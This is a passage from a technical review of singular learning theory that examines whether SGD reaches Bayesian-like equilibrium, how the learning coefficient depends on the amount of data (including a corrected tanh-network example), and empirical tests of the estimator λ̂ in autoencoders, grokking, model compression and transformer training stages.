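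In equilibrium, the fluctuation–dissipation theorem ties the response to a push to the decay of spontaneous fluctuations:

R(τ) = −(1/T) dC/dτ,

where R(τ) is the response after a time τ and C(τ) is the correlation between fluctuations a time τ apart. Li and Goldenfeld find that this holds for ρ below 1 and fails above it. Along an unused direction, a push has a permanent effect although the batch noise never causes any fluctuation there. Even below 1 the match with thermal physics is partly formal. The effective temperature is half the mean squared error of the initial weights, and batch noise doesn't enter it.

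Li and Goldenfeld link this memory to the good performance of networks with more weights than examples. For weights that start at zero and a teacher whose squared weights average s, the final test error above the threshold is

s(ρ − 1)/ρ + Dρ/(ρ − 1).

The second term is infinite at ρ = 1 and falls as weights are added, because a smaller share of the movement goes into fitting noise. The first term grows, because the model learns less of the teacher. With D = 0.1 and s = 1, the error at ρ = 1.5 is 0.63, well below the 1.1 from always predicting zero. But with D = s = 1, the values used in the simulation that compares errors on both sides of the threshold, the formula never falls below 2, the error from always predicting zero. Broken ergodicity thus limits how much noise the model fits above the threshold, but good generalisation also requires a strong enough signal. The model has flat directions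 but no crossings, and because it is linear, it learns no features.

### Whether degenerate regions trap SGD

If noise disappears in flat directions, degenerate regions might hold SGD in place instead of attracting it. In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024), Guillaume Corlouer tests this with models f(input) = Q(x, y) × input, where Q is a polynomial and the correct output is pure noise. The loss is proportional to Q². Where Q = 0, the gradient noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so directions with zero curvature also have zero noise.

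One experiment used the loss (x² + y²)²x², whose minima form the line x = 0. Its learning coefficient is ⅓ at the origin and ½ elsewhere on the line. Across the line the loss is quadratic, so noise in x remains and pushes y towards the origin, as in the valley example. All the runs moved towards the origin but slowed as they approached it. The drift formula predicts this slowing, because the curvature near the line is 2y⁴, so y shrinks at a rate proportional to y³ and each halving of y takes four times as long as the one before.

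Changing the last factor to x⁴ makes the curvature across the line zero as well. The gradient noise then vanishes everywhere on the line, and 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each stayed spread along it. The Bayesian posterior instead concentrated increasingly at the origin as data accumulated. Its preference for the origin grows only logarithmically, because λ is ¼ both there and on the rest of the line and just the multiplicity differs. This makes the contrast with the runs weaker, but they still showed no sign of moving, although no barrier blocked them.

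In another experiment, a barrier separated a sharp minimum from a degenerate one, and the runs quickly left the sharp minimum. This may not have been thermal escape, since the loss given in the post has a curvature of about 336 at that minimum, and plain gradient descent becomes unstable above 2/η = 200.

These models have only one or two parameters, but part of the argument applies to any network. If moving in some direction changes no prediction, no example's gradient has a component in that direction, so no batch can push the network along it. This holds for every exact symmetry of an architecture. The only remaining movement along these directions is the slow drift from finite steps, which Ziyin and colleagues describe.

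Defenders of the thermal picture can reply that the noise causes the trapping, rather than the landscape. Near the line in the second experiment, the loss is approximately x⁴y⁴, a case of Larsson's two-valley example. With isotropic noise, y drifts towards the origin at rate −1/y, and the limiting process reaches it with probability 1. Adding a little Gaussian noise to each SGD step would therefore let the runs escape, but it would raise the loss somewhat.

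In the model of Li and Goldenfeld, weight decay shrinks the weights in unused directions towards zero, so the influence of the starting point fades and the peak in the test error becomes finite. But weight decay supplies no noise in those directions, so the weights there converge to a single value, whereas a Gibbs distribution would spread them out. The influence of the starting point also takes about 1/(ηγ) steps to fade, where γ is the rate at which the weights shrink. For η = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, that is 100,000 steps.

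SGD might still reach equilibrium with longer training. Corlouer conjectures that, in the first experiment, SGD and the posterior would both concentrate at the origin after infinite time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's *Almost Bayesian* models late training as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that any local steady state is effectively a Bayesian posterior at a different temperature, adjusted for how accessible each region is.

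How long training would need to reach equilibrium depends on the data. In language modelling, the next word is often uncertain, so gradients keep varying between batches even at the best parameters. If the model matches the data distribution, the covariance of these gradients equals the Hessian, and the noise acts like label noise. The noise then causes drift wherever the curvature across a valley varies. But this drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, and training schedules usually lower η towards the end. A tenfold cut in η makes the drift take 100 times as many steps.

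## Is the degeneracy exact, or does it depend on the amount of data?

Even where training does reach a Gibbs distribution, the shape of that distribution depends on the amount of data. A direction with a tiny curvature looks flat until there are enough examples to detect the curvature, and a large network may have millions of such directions. In singular learning theory's usual limit, the amount of data grows while the network stays the same size, so every nonzero curvature eventually affects the distribution. If the network grows with the data, the curvature in some directions may never become detectable.

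### A curvature too small to see

Let K = a² + δb², where δ is small and positive, and let the prior be uniform on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. K is an ordinary bowl, so its learning coefficient λ is 1. If δ were 0, K would be a valley with λ = ½. The exact coefficient therefore jumps from ½ to 1 as soon as δ is positive, however small.

The corresponding measurement changes smoothly. Under the posterior at β = 1, the average of nK equals the slope of the free energy against log n, and it approaches λ as n goes to infinity. This is, up to the choice of temperature, what the sampling estimator of λ measures, so it can carry the same symbol, λ̂. The direction a contributes ½ to it. While n is far below 1/δ, the data leave b free to take any value in the square, and b contributes only about nδ/3. Once n is well above 1/δ, b contributes ½ as well. For δ = 10⁻⁶:

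| Observations n | Contribution of b | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.503 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With many directions, the two limits can give very different answers. Let K = Σ e^(−k) bₖ² for k from 1 to 100. The exact coefficient is 50. With a million observations, however, we can detect only curvatures above about one in a million, which means k up to log n ≈ 14, so λ̂ is about 7. λ̂ grows as ½ log n and doesn't reach 50 until n passes e¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁴³. If the number of directions goes to infinity first, λ̂ never levels off, and the free energy grows as ¼(log n)² instead of λ log n. Nothing in this example is singular, so the BIC is formally correct, yet it would fail just as badly at any realistic n.

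### A network that learns to output zero

In *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob argues that real singular models behave like this. His example is a network with one input, one output and 128 hidden tanh neurons, f(x) = Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx). The inputs are normally distributed and the correct output is always zero. The network has 256 parameters, and when they are all zero, every entry of the Hessian is zero too.

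Vaintrob expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which serve the same purpose for normally distributed inputs as sine waves do in a Fourier series. If cₖ is the coefficient of the k-th polynomial, or mode, the excess loss is proportional to Σ cₖ². For a smooth function, these coefficients shrink quickly, at a rate that depends on the distance from the real line to the nearest complex number where the function becomes infinite. For tanh, that distance is π/2. With incoming weights between −1 and 1, cₖ² falls roughly as exp(−π√k) for odd k. The even coefficients are zero because tanh is an odd function.

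A mode affects the posterior only if ncₖ² is about 1 or more, so k has to be below about (log n/π)². A million observations resolve about 10 odd modes, and 10¹² observations resolve about 39. Each mode can add at most ½ to λ̂, so λ̂ can't exceed about 5 with a million observations or about 20 with 10¹². Vaintrob conjectures that λ̂ grows in proportion to (log n)², up to the singular limit. The free energy, whose slope against log n is λ̂, would then grow as (log n)³.

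In a sampling experiment, the square root of λ̂ rose roughly linearly with log n, which agrees with the conjecture. Vaintrob computed the population loss by numerical integration, so the experiment needed no data and n was just an inverse temperature. Sampling at such low temperatures is difficult, as the post acknowledges, and the measurement could be flawed.

The post gives the exact coefficient as 64, because the incoming weights are free when all 128 output weights are zero, and each of the remaining 128 directions contributes ½. Resolving 128 odd modes would take about e^(π√255) ≈ 6 × 10²¹ observations, ignoring constant factors. Vaintrob concludes that the singular structure appears only at data sizes "larger than the size of the visible universe".

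### The correction

The value 64 is wrong. Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on singular learning theory, pointed this out in the comments, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same objection. Aoyagi and Watanabe had published the exact coefficient for this case in 2005. As Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, restates it, a network with H hidden neurons has

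λ = (H + q² + q)/(4q + 2),

where q is the whole-number part of √H. For H = 128, q is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a rule that produces this number. The rule starts with the number of incoming weights on spare neurons, here 128, and subtracts the powers of x in the Taylor series of tanh in increasing order. Each power subtracted in full adds ½ to λ, and a remainder too small for the next power adds a proportional share of ½. The eleven powers 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 21 sum to 121, which leaves 7, or 7/23 of the next power. The rule therefore gives λ = ½(11 + 7/23) ≈ 5.65. In general it gives only an upper bound, but with one input it matches the known exact values.

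These values reflect a trade-off in the posterior. Shrinking all 128 incoming weights by a factor of e adds 128 to the free energy, because it confines 128 parameters to a narrower range. It also weakens the xᵐ term of the output by a factor of eᵐ, which lowers the free energy by m for every term that the data can resolve. With 11 resolved terms the total reduction is 121, which is less than the 128 added, so the posterior doesn't favour shrinking. A twelfth term would raise the reduction to 144. The posterior would then move towards small incoming weights, where the singularity is, and λ̂ would stop growing.

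The network therefore has to resolve about 12 modes to reach the singular limit, rather than the 128 the post required. By the post's formula, that could happen at n ≈ 3.5 million at the earliest. The real plateau may come much later, because the neurons' outputs are nearly proportional to one another as functions of x, which makes the higher modes hard to vary separately. But the argument no longer implies that the limit is out of reach for a 256-parameter network, and extrapolating the measured curve up to 64 is no longer meaningful.

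Vaintrob accepted the correction and explained that the figure came from a misremembered result, but maintained that the fundamental issue remains. This seems right for wide networks. The number of modes needed grows as √H, so the minimum n grows as roughly exp(4.4 H^¼), faster than any power of the width. With 10,000 neurons, the minimum n is about 2 × 10¹⁹. The post still gives 64, though Vaintrob intended to update it after publishing a short note with a lower bound on λ.

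The number 64 does belong to a closely related model. Watanabe shows that if the incoming weights are random and fixed, so that only the 128 output weights learn, the coefficient is exactly H/2. This model is regular, with a positive curvature νₕ in every direction, and the main term of its expected prediction error in Watanabe's derivation is

½ Σ νₕ/(nνₕ + 1).

A direction contributes its full 1/(2n) only when n is far above 1/νₕ. Most of the curvatures νₕ are tiny, so Vaintrob's original estimate of the data required holds here. Training the first layer as well introduces singularities, which in this example reduce the amount of data needed to reach the limit.

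Gerraty also objected that the example doesn't generalise to every architecture. Without the tanh, the network computes f(x) = (Σ aᵢbᵢ)x. It has one mode at any width, λ is ½, and a modest dataset is enough to reach the limit. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for deeper and wider linear networks. With 10 inputs, 10 outputs and biases, a two-layer linear network that learns the zero function has λ = 55 whether it has 20 hidden units or 20,000. Gerraty added that some ReLU networks also have coefficients independent of width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks, and the post had already made exceptions for highly symmetric tasks on linear models and for models of about 20 parameters.

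### Two earlier arguments

Vaintrob had already argued against the singular limit in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, using two examples. One is modular addition, where the leading part of the mean-field free energy is a fixed amount per neuron. This amount is an integral over the whole distribution of neurons and need not be rational, whereas λ always is. Vaintrob infers that no single singular point dominates the free energy.

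The mean-field result holds when n is below some exponential of the number of neurons. Watanabe's theorem applies beyond that range, so the two results don't contradict each other. The disagreement is about which one applies to a network of practical size, and for wide layers the mean-field range is much larger.

The other example is matrix factorisation. A two-layer linear network is trained to reproduce a target matrix as the product of two narrower ones, as engineers do when they compress a weight matrix. The posterior depends on the target's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. Singular learning theory gives an exact answer if some singular values are zero and n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero one. In trained networks, however, most singular values follow a power law, sᵢ = i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and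 0.5.

A power law has no gap separating large values from negligible ones. Suppose α = ½ and n = 100. Singular values well below 1/√n = 0.1 are undetectable, and the 100th singular value is at this cut-off. But 376 singular values, from the 25th to the 400th, are within a factor of two of it. With n = 10,000, about 37,500 are that close to the new cut-off, if the matrix is large enough to have that many. More data doesn't produce a clean separation until there is enough to resolve the entire matrix.

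Vaintrob reports that rounding the small singular values to zero gives the wrong free energy, including the wrong power of n, but omits the calculation, so this is weaker evidence than the tanh example. Vaintrob also concedes that the few singular values outside the power law might matter most, or that factorising one matrix might be a poor model of training a network.

### Are exact singularities stable?

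These examples illustrate a more general claim that an exact singularity beyond those due to symmetry is infinitely unlikely. A small change to the loss usually destroys it. The zero function is special because a network with no neurons can represent it. If the correct function were a small but complicated curve that needed all 128 neurons, the crossings would disappear and λ would rise to 128, half the number of parameters. With a moderate amount of data, however, one could not tell this curve from the zero function, and λ̂ would hardly change. Vaintrob compares asking which singularity controls a task to asking for the polynomial degree of an arbitrary continuous function, which has no degree even though polynomials can approximate it as closely as one likes.

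The claim is too strong if it covers every kind of degeneracy. The symmetries of ReLU neurons and attention heads leave the network's function unchanged, so they hold for any data and any target.

Vaintrob grants this but considers the effect of such symmetries small, and a count for GPT-2 small supports that view. Each of its 144 attention heads has 4,096 flat directions from the query and key matrices and another 4,096 from the value and output matrices. The total is about 1.2 million, or 1% of the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of the parameters behave like stiff directions. Even if that estimate is off by several times, exact symmetry in the attention heads explains very little of the apparent flatness. The rest must come from exact coincidences, which are unlikely with natural data, or from curvatures too small to detect with the data available.

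Depth may favour near-singular solutions. Vaintrob suggests that later layers can correct small errors made by earlier ones, so solutions some distance from a singularity have almost the same loss as solutions on it. Vaintrob also expects true singularities to matter at fairly coarse tolerances and in small, well-defined parts of a network, such as the few waves that a network uses for modular addition. Vaintrob accepts that λ̂ measures the volume of a low-loss region at a chosen tolerance, and that this volume governs how well a Bayesian model generalises, but disputes reading λ̂ as the exponent of a singularity.

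### Which patterns in the data the estimate reflects

Researchers in singular learning theory have made a similar point. According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), the basic guarantee for the estimator is that its bias vanishes in the limit of infinite data. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) ask what the estimator measures with finite data. They treat a language as a table of probabilities for each continuation given each context, and decompose the table into modes ranked by singular value. Two tokens that occur only together form a mode whose singular value is the square root of the pair's frequency, so a pair that occurs once in a million positions has a singular value of 0.001.

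Dropping the weakest modes gives a simplified "effective" distribution. Chen and Murfet prove that λ̂ is nearly the same for the true and effective distributions if the dropped modes barely affect the network's loss or gradients. For example, a network too small to memorise rare pairs gets almost no gradient towards learning them. The bound on the difference grows with nβ, the factor that multiplies the loss during sampling, so raising nβ can make λ̂ sensitive to weaker modes. The result would also explain why the estimator gives stable values at parameters that are not exact minima of the population loss.

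The proof requires the spring strength γ to exceed nβ times the largest rate at which the gradient changes. The spring is then stronger than the scaled loss in every direction, so a quadratic direction adds less than ¼ to λ̂ instead of the usual ½. The transformer study that used nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01 would satisfy this condition only if no curvature of the loss exceeded about 0.0003. The theorem makes the microscope picture plausible but does not cover the way researchers normally use the estimator.

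It also doesn't account for Vaintrob's example. When the correct output is zero, the data has no patterns to drop, but λ̂ still depends on n because the network's own response to its weights limits the resolution. Vaintrob commented that the paper simplifies the training signal but still describes the landscape in purely geometric terms.

### A dimension that changes with sample size

One can also define the effective dimension at each sample size from the start. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, take the test loss U(N) after training on N examples and define the learning capacity as

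C(N) = −N² dU/dN.

If the test loss exceeds its lowest possible value by λ/N, then C equals λ. Otherwise, C equals λ̂ minus the slope of λ̂ against log N, so C and λ̂ agree only where λ̂ has levelled off. If λ̂ were growing as (log N)², C would be 18% lower than λ̂ at N = 50,000.

For image classifiers and synthetic data, Chen and colleagues measured the test loss at 14 sample sizes from 200 to 50,000, training 100 networks at each. The capacity rose with N and ended far below the number of weights:

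| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity at the largest N |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Handwritten digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| AllCNN | Small colour photographs | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide ResNet | Small colour photographs | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| LSTM | Wikipedia text (N = 2 million) | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

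Synthetic data gave the clearest sign that the amount of data matters. The inputs had 200 dimensions, with variances that shrank by a factor of e^κ from each dimension to the next. At N = 50,000, the same network had a capacity of 1,117 for κ = 0.1 and 70 for κ = 20. At κ = 20, the second dimension has about two billionths of the variance of the first, so the input is effectively a single number. An exact λ does not depend on such differences of scale, at least for a network that can reproduce the correct function, because every dimension would be detectable with infinite data.

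Chen and colleagues report that the capacity levels off at both small and large N for most networks, which would favour a fixed λ. But their main estimates come from fitting an S-shaped curve in log N, which levels off at both ends by construction. A polynomial fit gave similar results, but they constrained it so that the capacity could only rise. AllCNN and the LSTM showed no upper plateau, and neither did the photograph classifiers when Chen and colleagues estimated the capacity with Langevin sampling. For the digit networks, the uncertainty is almost as large as the estimate.

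### Looking for a plateau

A direct test would measure λ̂ over many values of n and several widths without assuming the shape of the curve. The tanh network is a good place to start because its exact coefficients are known. The last column below gives the smallest n at which the mode count permits a plateau, ignoring constant factors.

| Hidden neurons | Half the parameters | Exact λ, first layer fixed | Exact λ, both layers trained | Earliest plateau with both trained |
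|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 16 | 2.82 | 3 × 10⁴ |
| 128 | 128 | 64 | 5.65 | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 512 | 512 | 256 | 11.31 | 1 × 10⁹ |

If the mode picture is correct, the curves for different widths should nearly coincide at first, then level off in order of width, starting with the narrowest network. In a joint limit like Gardner's, λ̂ per weight would instead depend only on the number of examples per weight. Numerical integration can compute the population loss to any precision, so the difficulty is getting the sampler to reach equilibrium at temperatures as low as one billionth.

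For a trained language model, the equivalent experiment is to vary nβ over several orders of magnitude at one checkpoint, with chains long enough to explore the softest directions that the spring allows. If λ̂ stayed constant over a factor of 1,000 in nβ, that would be good evidence of a gap between detectable and undetectable curvatures, though it couldn't show that the undetectable ones were exactly zero. Vaintrob expects no such plateau at practical scales. If λ̂ keeps rising with nβ, a single value means little without the nβ and γ used to measure it, and comparisons between networks must use the same settings.

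## Do degeneracy measures predict what trained networks do?

Only experiments can show whether the learning coefficient λ is informative about networks trained by gradient descent. Researchers have claimed that its sampling estimate, λ̂, correlates with behaviour such as how well a network generalises, that degeneracy causes this behaviour, and that SGD reaches each kind of solution about as often as sampling from the Bayesian posterior would. A correlation is weak evidence for the other two claims, because λ̂ usually changes during training along with the loss, the curvature and the size of the weights.

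### Transitions in a toy autoencoder

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied one small enough to compare SGD with the posterior directly. It has six inputs, two hidden dimensions and the formula

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each example has a single nonzero input, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The six columns of W are points in a plane, one per input, so the network has to store six features in two dimensions. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points at which four, five or six of the columns form a regular polygon. They derived λ for three of the configurations:

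| Configuration | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth output zero | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, sixth output constant at 1/12, the average of that input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The network has 18 parameters. Rotating all the columns together never changes the loss, so the hexagon has 17 stiff directions and λ = 17/2. In the first pentagon, the sixth column and its bias can also vary freely, which leaves 14 stiff directions. Counting positive Hessian eigenvalues would give the same values, so these three cases do not test the part of singular learning theory that goes beyond that count. The squares are more degenerate, but the loss is not analytic there.

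The first pentagon has a higher loss and a lower λ than the hexagon, so the posterior should concentrate on the pentagon when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues predicted a switch to the hexagon at about 600 examples. They then sampled the posterior for ten datasets of each size and saw the switch between 600 and 700. A switch at a very different size would have counted against the free-energy formula. The prediction depends on constant terms. Without them, the loss and λ log n terms would balance at about 1,000 examples.

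The SGD experiments used a fixed dataset of 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a square configuration, and 400 others started from samples from the posterior for 100 examples. The loss repeatedly plateaued at the values it takes at the known critical points, and λ̂ was higher on the plateaus with lower loss. The same configurations therefore shape both SGD training and the Bayesian posterior.

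However, SGD's transitions between configurations do not match the posterior's. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from a pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior for 1,000 examples had already shifted to the hexagon. Some runs moved from the first pentagon to the second instead. The second pentagon has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so the free energy, ignoring constants, does not explain why runs would stop there. A barrier may block the move to the hexagon, or the move may just be very unlikely at each step.

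Chen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever SGD moves between two configurations, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. The reverse need not be true. Since SGD transitions lower the loss, the main way to refute the hypothesis would be to find one that also lowers λ. They listed eight SGD transitions, six of them between squares. The estimate λ̂ rose in all eight, but they could not establish a Bayesian counterpart for two of the transitions between squares. At the most singular points, λ̂ was negative without further tuning, so only the ranking of the estimates was usable there.

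### Opposing staircases

Gradient descent can produce plateaus and sudden drops without noise or a posterior. In a linear network with two weight matrices, suitable starting weights make each singular value s of the target map evolve separately. Levine gives the equation for the learned amount a,

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a = 0.0001, the network has learned half of a mode with s = 1 by time 4.6τ, and half of a mode with s = 0.5 by time 8.5τ. Between these times the loss stays near a saddle at which only the larger mode is present.

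*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) extends this picture to ReLU, convolutional and quadratic networks and to linear self-attention. At the first saddle, the network computes a function that a network with one hidden unit could also compute, and later stages need more units. The gradient and small starting weights are enough to explain why networks become more complex as the loss falls. We would therefore expect λ̂ to rise under either account.

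Levine's open problem "Opposing staircases" is to connect the two accounts precisely in deep linear networks. At the k-th plateau, the network is near a saddle where it has learned only the k largest modes. Since λ is undefined at a saddle, solving the problem means finding the right local quantity, computing it at each saddle, and proving or disproving that it increases as gradient flow descends from one plateau to the next.

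Levine suggests a two-sided exponent, which measures how the volume of nearby parameters with loss within ε of the saddle's, above or below, scales with ε. But this exponent can't exceed 1 at a saddle. Any short path from below the saddle's loss to above it has to cross this band of width 2ε, and because the slope is bounded, the crossing takes a distance at least proportional to ε. The volume is therefore at least proportional to ε. With two weight matrices, the exponent is exactly 1 at every saddle. For ten inputs, ten hidden units, ten outputs and ten modes to learn, it would stay at 1 on all the plateaus and then jump to 50 at the final minimum, instead of rising in a staircase.

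Levine also proposes running the sampling estimator along a simulated staircase as a first check. With two weights and loss ½(s − ab)², the saddle at the origin has curvatures s and −s. If the estimator's spring strength γ is 2nβs, the quadratic approximation gives λ̂ = −1/3 at the saddle and 1/4 at the minimum a = b = √s, while the two-sided exponent falls from 1 to 1/2. This suggests that an upward step in λ̂ may show only that the network has left a region with downhill directions.

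### Grokking

In grokking, the training loss is already low during the long delay before the network generalises, so a drop in training loss cannot explain a change in λ̂ as it can when the loss falls in steps. Singular learning theory suggests that the network moves from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. Rubin and colleagues instead use mean-field theory to describe this change as neurons aligning with the task.

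Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tested this on addition modulo 53. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that square their inputs, using 100 random seeds, and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate, λ̂, rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy rose sharply. A λ̂ that stayed flat or kept rising would have counted against the account.

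The Hessian trace, the sum of all the curvatures, also peaked before the network generalised and then fell. It diverged from λ̂ only after both accuracies had levelled off, when λ̂ kept falling and the trace began to rise. During the transition, λ̂ therefore gave little information that the trace did not.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but these don't support the proposed ranking of the two solutions. With p = 53 and K = 1,024 hidden neurons, the memorising solution has λ between p(2p − 1)/2 ≈ 2,783 and pK/2 = 27,136, while the formula for the generalising solution gives K(3p − 1)/2 = 80,896. The comparison is unfair, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and so leaves out most of the parameters. The generalising value would also be lower if the trained network used fewer than K distinct neurons, but the network would have to use fewer than 344 for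 the value to drop below 27,136. The final λ̂ increased in proportion to width, which Cullen and colleagues take as evidence against a small solution padded with redundant neurons. The measured fall in λ̂ is therefore better evidence for their account than the formulas are.

A second test concerns how long grokking takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, proposed a rule modelled on the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions,

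time to grok ∝ exp(β_eff ΔF),

where ΔF is the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after it, and β_eff is an effective inverse temperature. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the number pairs for training. Only 168 of them grokked. Across these runs, the logarithm of the time decreased with ΔF, but the straight-line fit explained little of the variation.

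Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as support, but the formula as printed gives a positive slope if β_eff is positive, so it is unclear which result would have refuted the hypothesis. The Arrhenius law also uses the height of the barrier between two states. Their free energies alone do not determine this height, and Lakkapragada leaves measuring it to future work. In a repeat with 60 toy autoencoders, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to identify transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

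The same paper checks the estimator on models with known learning coefficients. For a linear network with a bottleneck of r units between 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the exact value is 100r − r²/2. The curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but its coefficients were 13–14% too small. For ordinary polynomials, the estimates also fell below half the number of polynomial coefficients. Lakkapragada attributes this to singularities created by restricting the inputs to a short interval. But a polynomial's values on any interval determine all its coefficients, so the restriction creates no exact degeneracy. It does make some curvatures extremely small. The largest models, with degrees up to 1,000, also had more coefficients than the 500 examples in the data.

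### Compressing language models

A network whose weights can move a long way without raising the loss should tolerate being stored with low precision. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this idea into a test of λ̂ on large models. If a network has d parameters and the loss may rise by ε, their argument compares the volume of one rounding cell with the volume of the low-loss region. This gives a minimum of about

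(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits per parameter. They rounded the weights of Pythia language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to evenly spaced values, and found the coarsest grid that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. They repeated this at checkpoints throughout training.

Checkpoints with a higher λ̂ needed finer grids. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a linear fit of λ̂ to the number of grid intervals explained at least 98% of the variation. No trend, or the opposite one, would have suggested that the estimator fails at this scale. The result supports the claim of correlation but doesn't confirm the formula, which is linear in the logarithm of the number of intervals rather than in the number itself. At ε = 0.5 the formula also gives at most half a bit per parameter, because λ can't exceed d/2, but the coarsest grid in the experiment takes two bits.

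Training time is a serious confounder. In most of the models λ̂ rises smoothly during training, and Urdshals and colleagues report similar curves when they plot the required precision against the training step. The data therefore can't separate an effect of λ̂ from the effect of anything else that grows with training. Other forms of compression gave weaker results. When weight matrices were replaced with low-rank approximations, compressibility mostly fell as λ̂ rose, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding random noise proportional to each weight gave the expected trend, but adding noise of the same size to every weight gave a more complicated one. Removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare with λ̂.

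The estimator's settings matter here too. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30. In the quadratic approximation, a direction with curvature h contributes ½h/(h + 10) to λ̂. If all curvatures are far below 10, each contributes about h/20, so the estimate would be close to one-twentieth of the Hessian trace. This assumes that the sampler reaches equilibrium, which it may not do in chains of 100 or 200 steps. Comparing λ̂ with the trace at a fixed training step would show whether λ̂ adds any information beyond ordinary curvature. Urdshals and colleagues list the estimate's dependence on nβ as an unsolved problem.

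### Stages of transformer training

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses λ̂ to divide training into stages. The researchers trained a language model with about 3 million parameters, and a regression transformer with about 50,000 to predict the next value of an unknown linear function from examples. They smoothed λ̂ as a function of the logarithm of training time and placed a boundary wherever the curve was almost flat. They looked for changes in what the models computed only after setting these boundaries.

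This divided the language model's training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow one another, then common longer sequences. In the third stage it developed attention heads that attend to the previous token. In the fourth it developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The model also got better at using information from earlier in the text. The regression transformer first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised to the kind of data it was trained on.

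Most of the stages coincided with a recognisable change, and training runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions. In the regression model, Hessian statistics did not show clear boundaries, so λ̂ had an advantage over simpler measures there. Boundaries at times when nothing changed in the models would have counted against the method, but the test is fairly lenient because the researchers chose different behavioural measures for each setting and had many changes to choose from.

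Hoogland and colleagues call the link to Bayesian learning an analogy. They applied the estimator throughout training, including at points that are not minima, where λ is undefined. λ̂ also fell during some stages, so the transformers don't follow the toy autoencoder's simple pattern of falling loss and rising complexity. When λ and the loss both fall, the later solution has lower free energy at every sample size, ignoring constant terms, so adding data would not cause the posterior to switch to it from the earlier one.

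### SGD compared with posterior samples

The most direct test of whether SGD samples the posterior is to train many networks and count how often they learn each function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an early version of this test. It compares the probabilities of functions under variants of SGD with those under Bayesian inference for a Gaussian process, the network's infinite-width limit. The probabilities were similar enough that the paper calls the evidence promising, although it discusses possible exceptions.

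In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Chris Mingard and colleagues trained several standard networks repeatedly on standard datasets, stopping each run when the network made no training errors. They used these runs to estimate the probability that SGD reaches a given function, and compared it with the function's posterior probability given zero training error. The two probabilities agreed to first order, and the few functions with high posterior probability also dominated the SGD runs. Smaller differences depended on the optimiser. The agreement is evidence against SGD itself being an important source of the preference for simple functions.

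This is good evidence about functions, but the theory of λ also makes predictions about parameters. SGD could find each function with the same probability as the posterior and still have the wrong distribution over the parameters that compute it. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) concludes that the steady distribution of weights under SGD differs from the posterior, even in linear networks. Adding enough isotropic noise to dominate the minibatch noise corrects this, but the algorithm is then no longer ordinary SGD.

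Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the claim that training samples the full posterior "likely false". They propose that SGD reaches low-loss regions with probability proportional to the prior volume of their neighbourhoods, but that its distribution inside each region may not match the posterior. In their experiments, networks that overfit occupied smaller volumes than networks that generalised, as this would predict. But this difference doesn't show that SGD reached a region because of its volume.

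Direct sampling is infeasible for large models. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing the trained 31-million-parameter Pythia model from its starting distribution, to within a small tolerance, is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Tests of the sampling claim at this scale therefore depend on estimated volumes, which can be off by many orders of magnitude.

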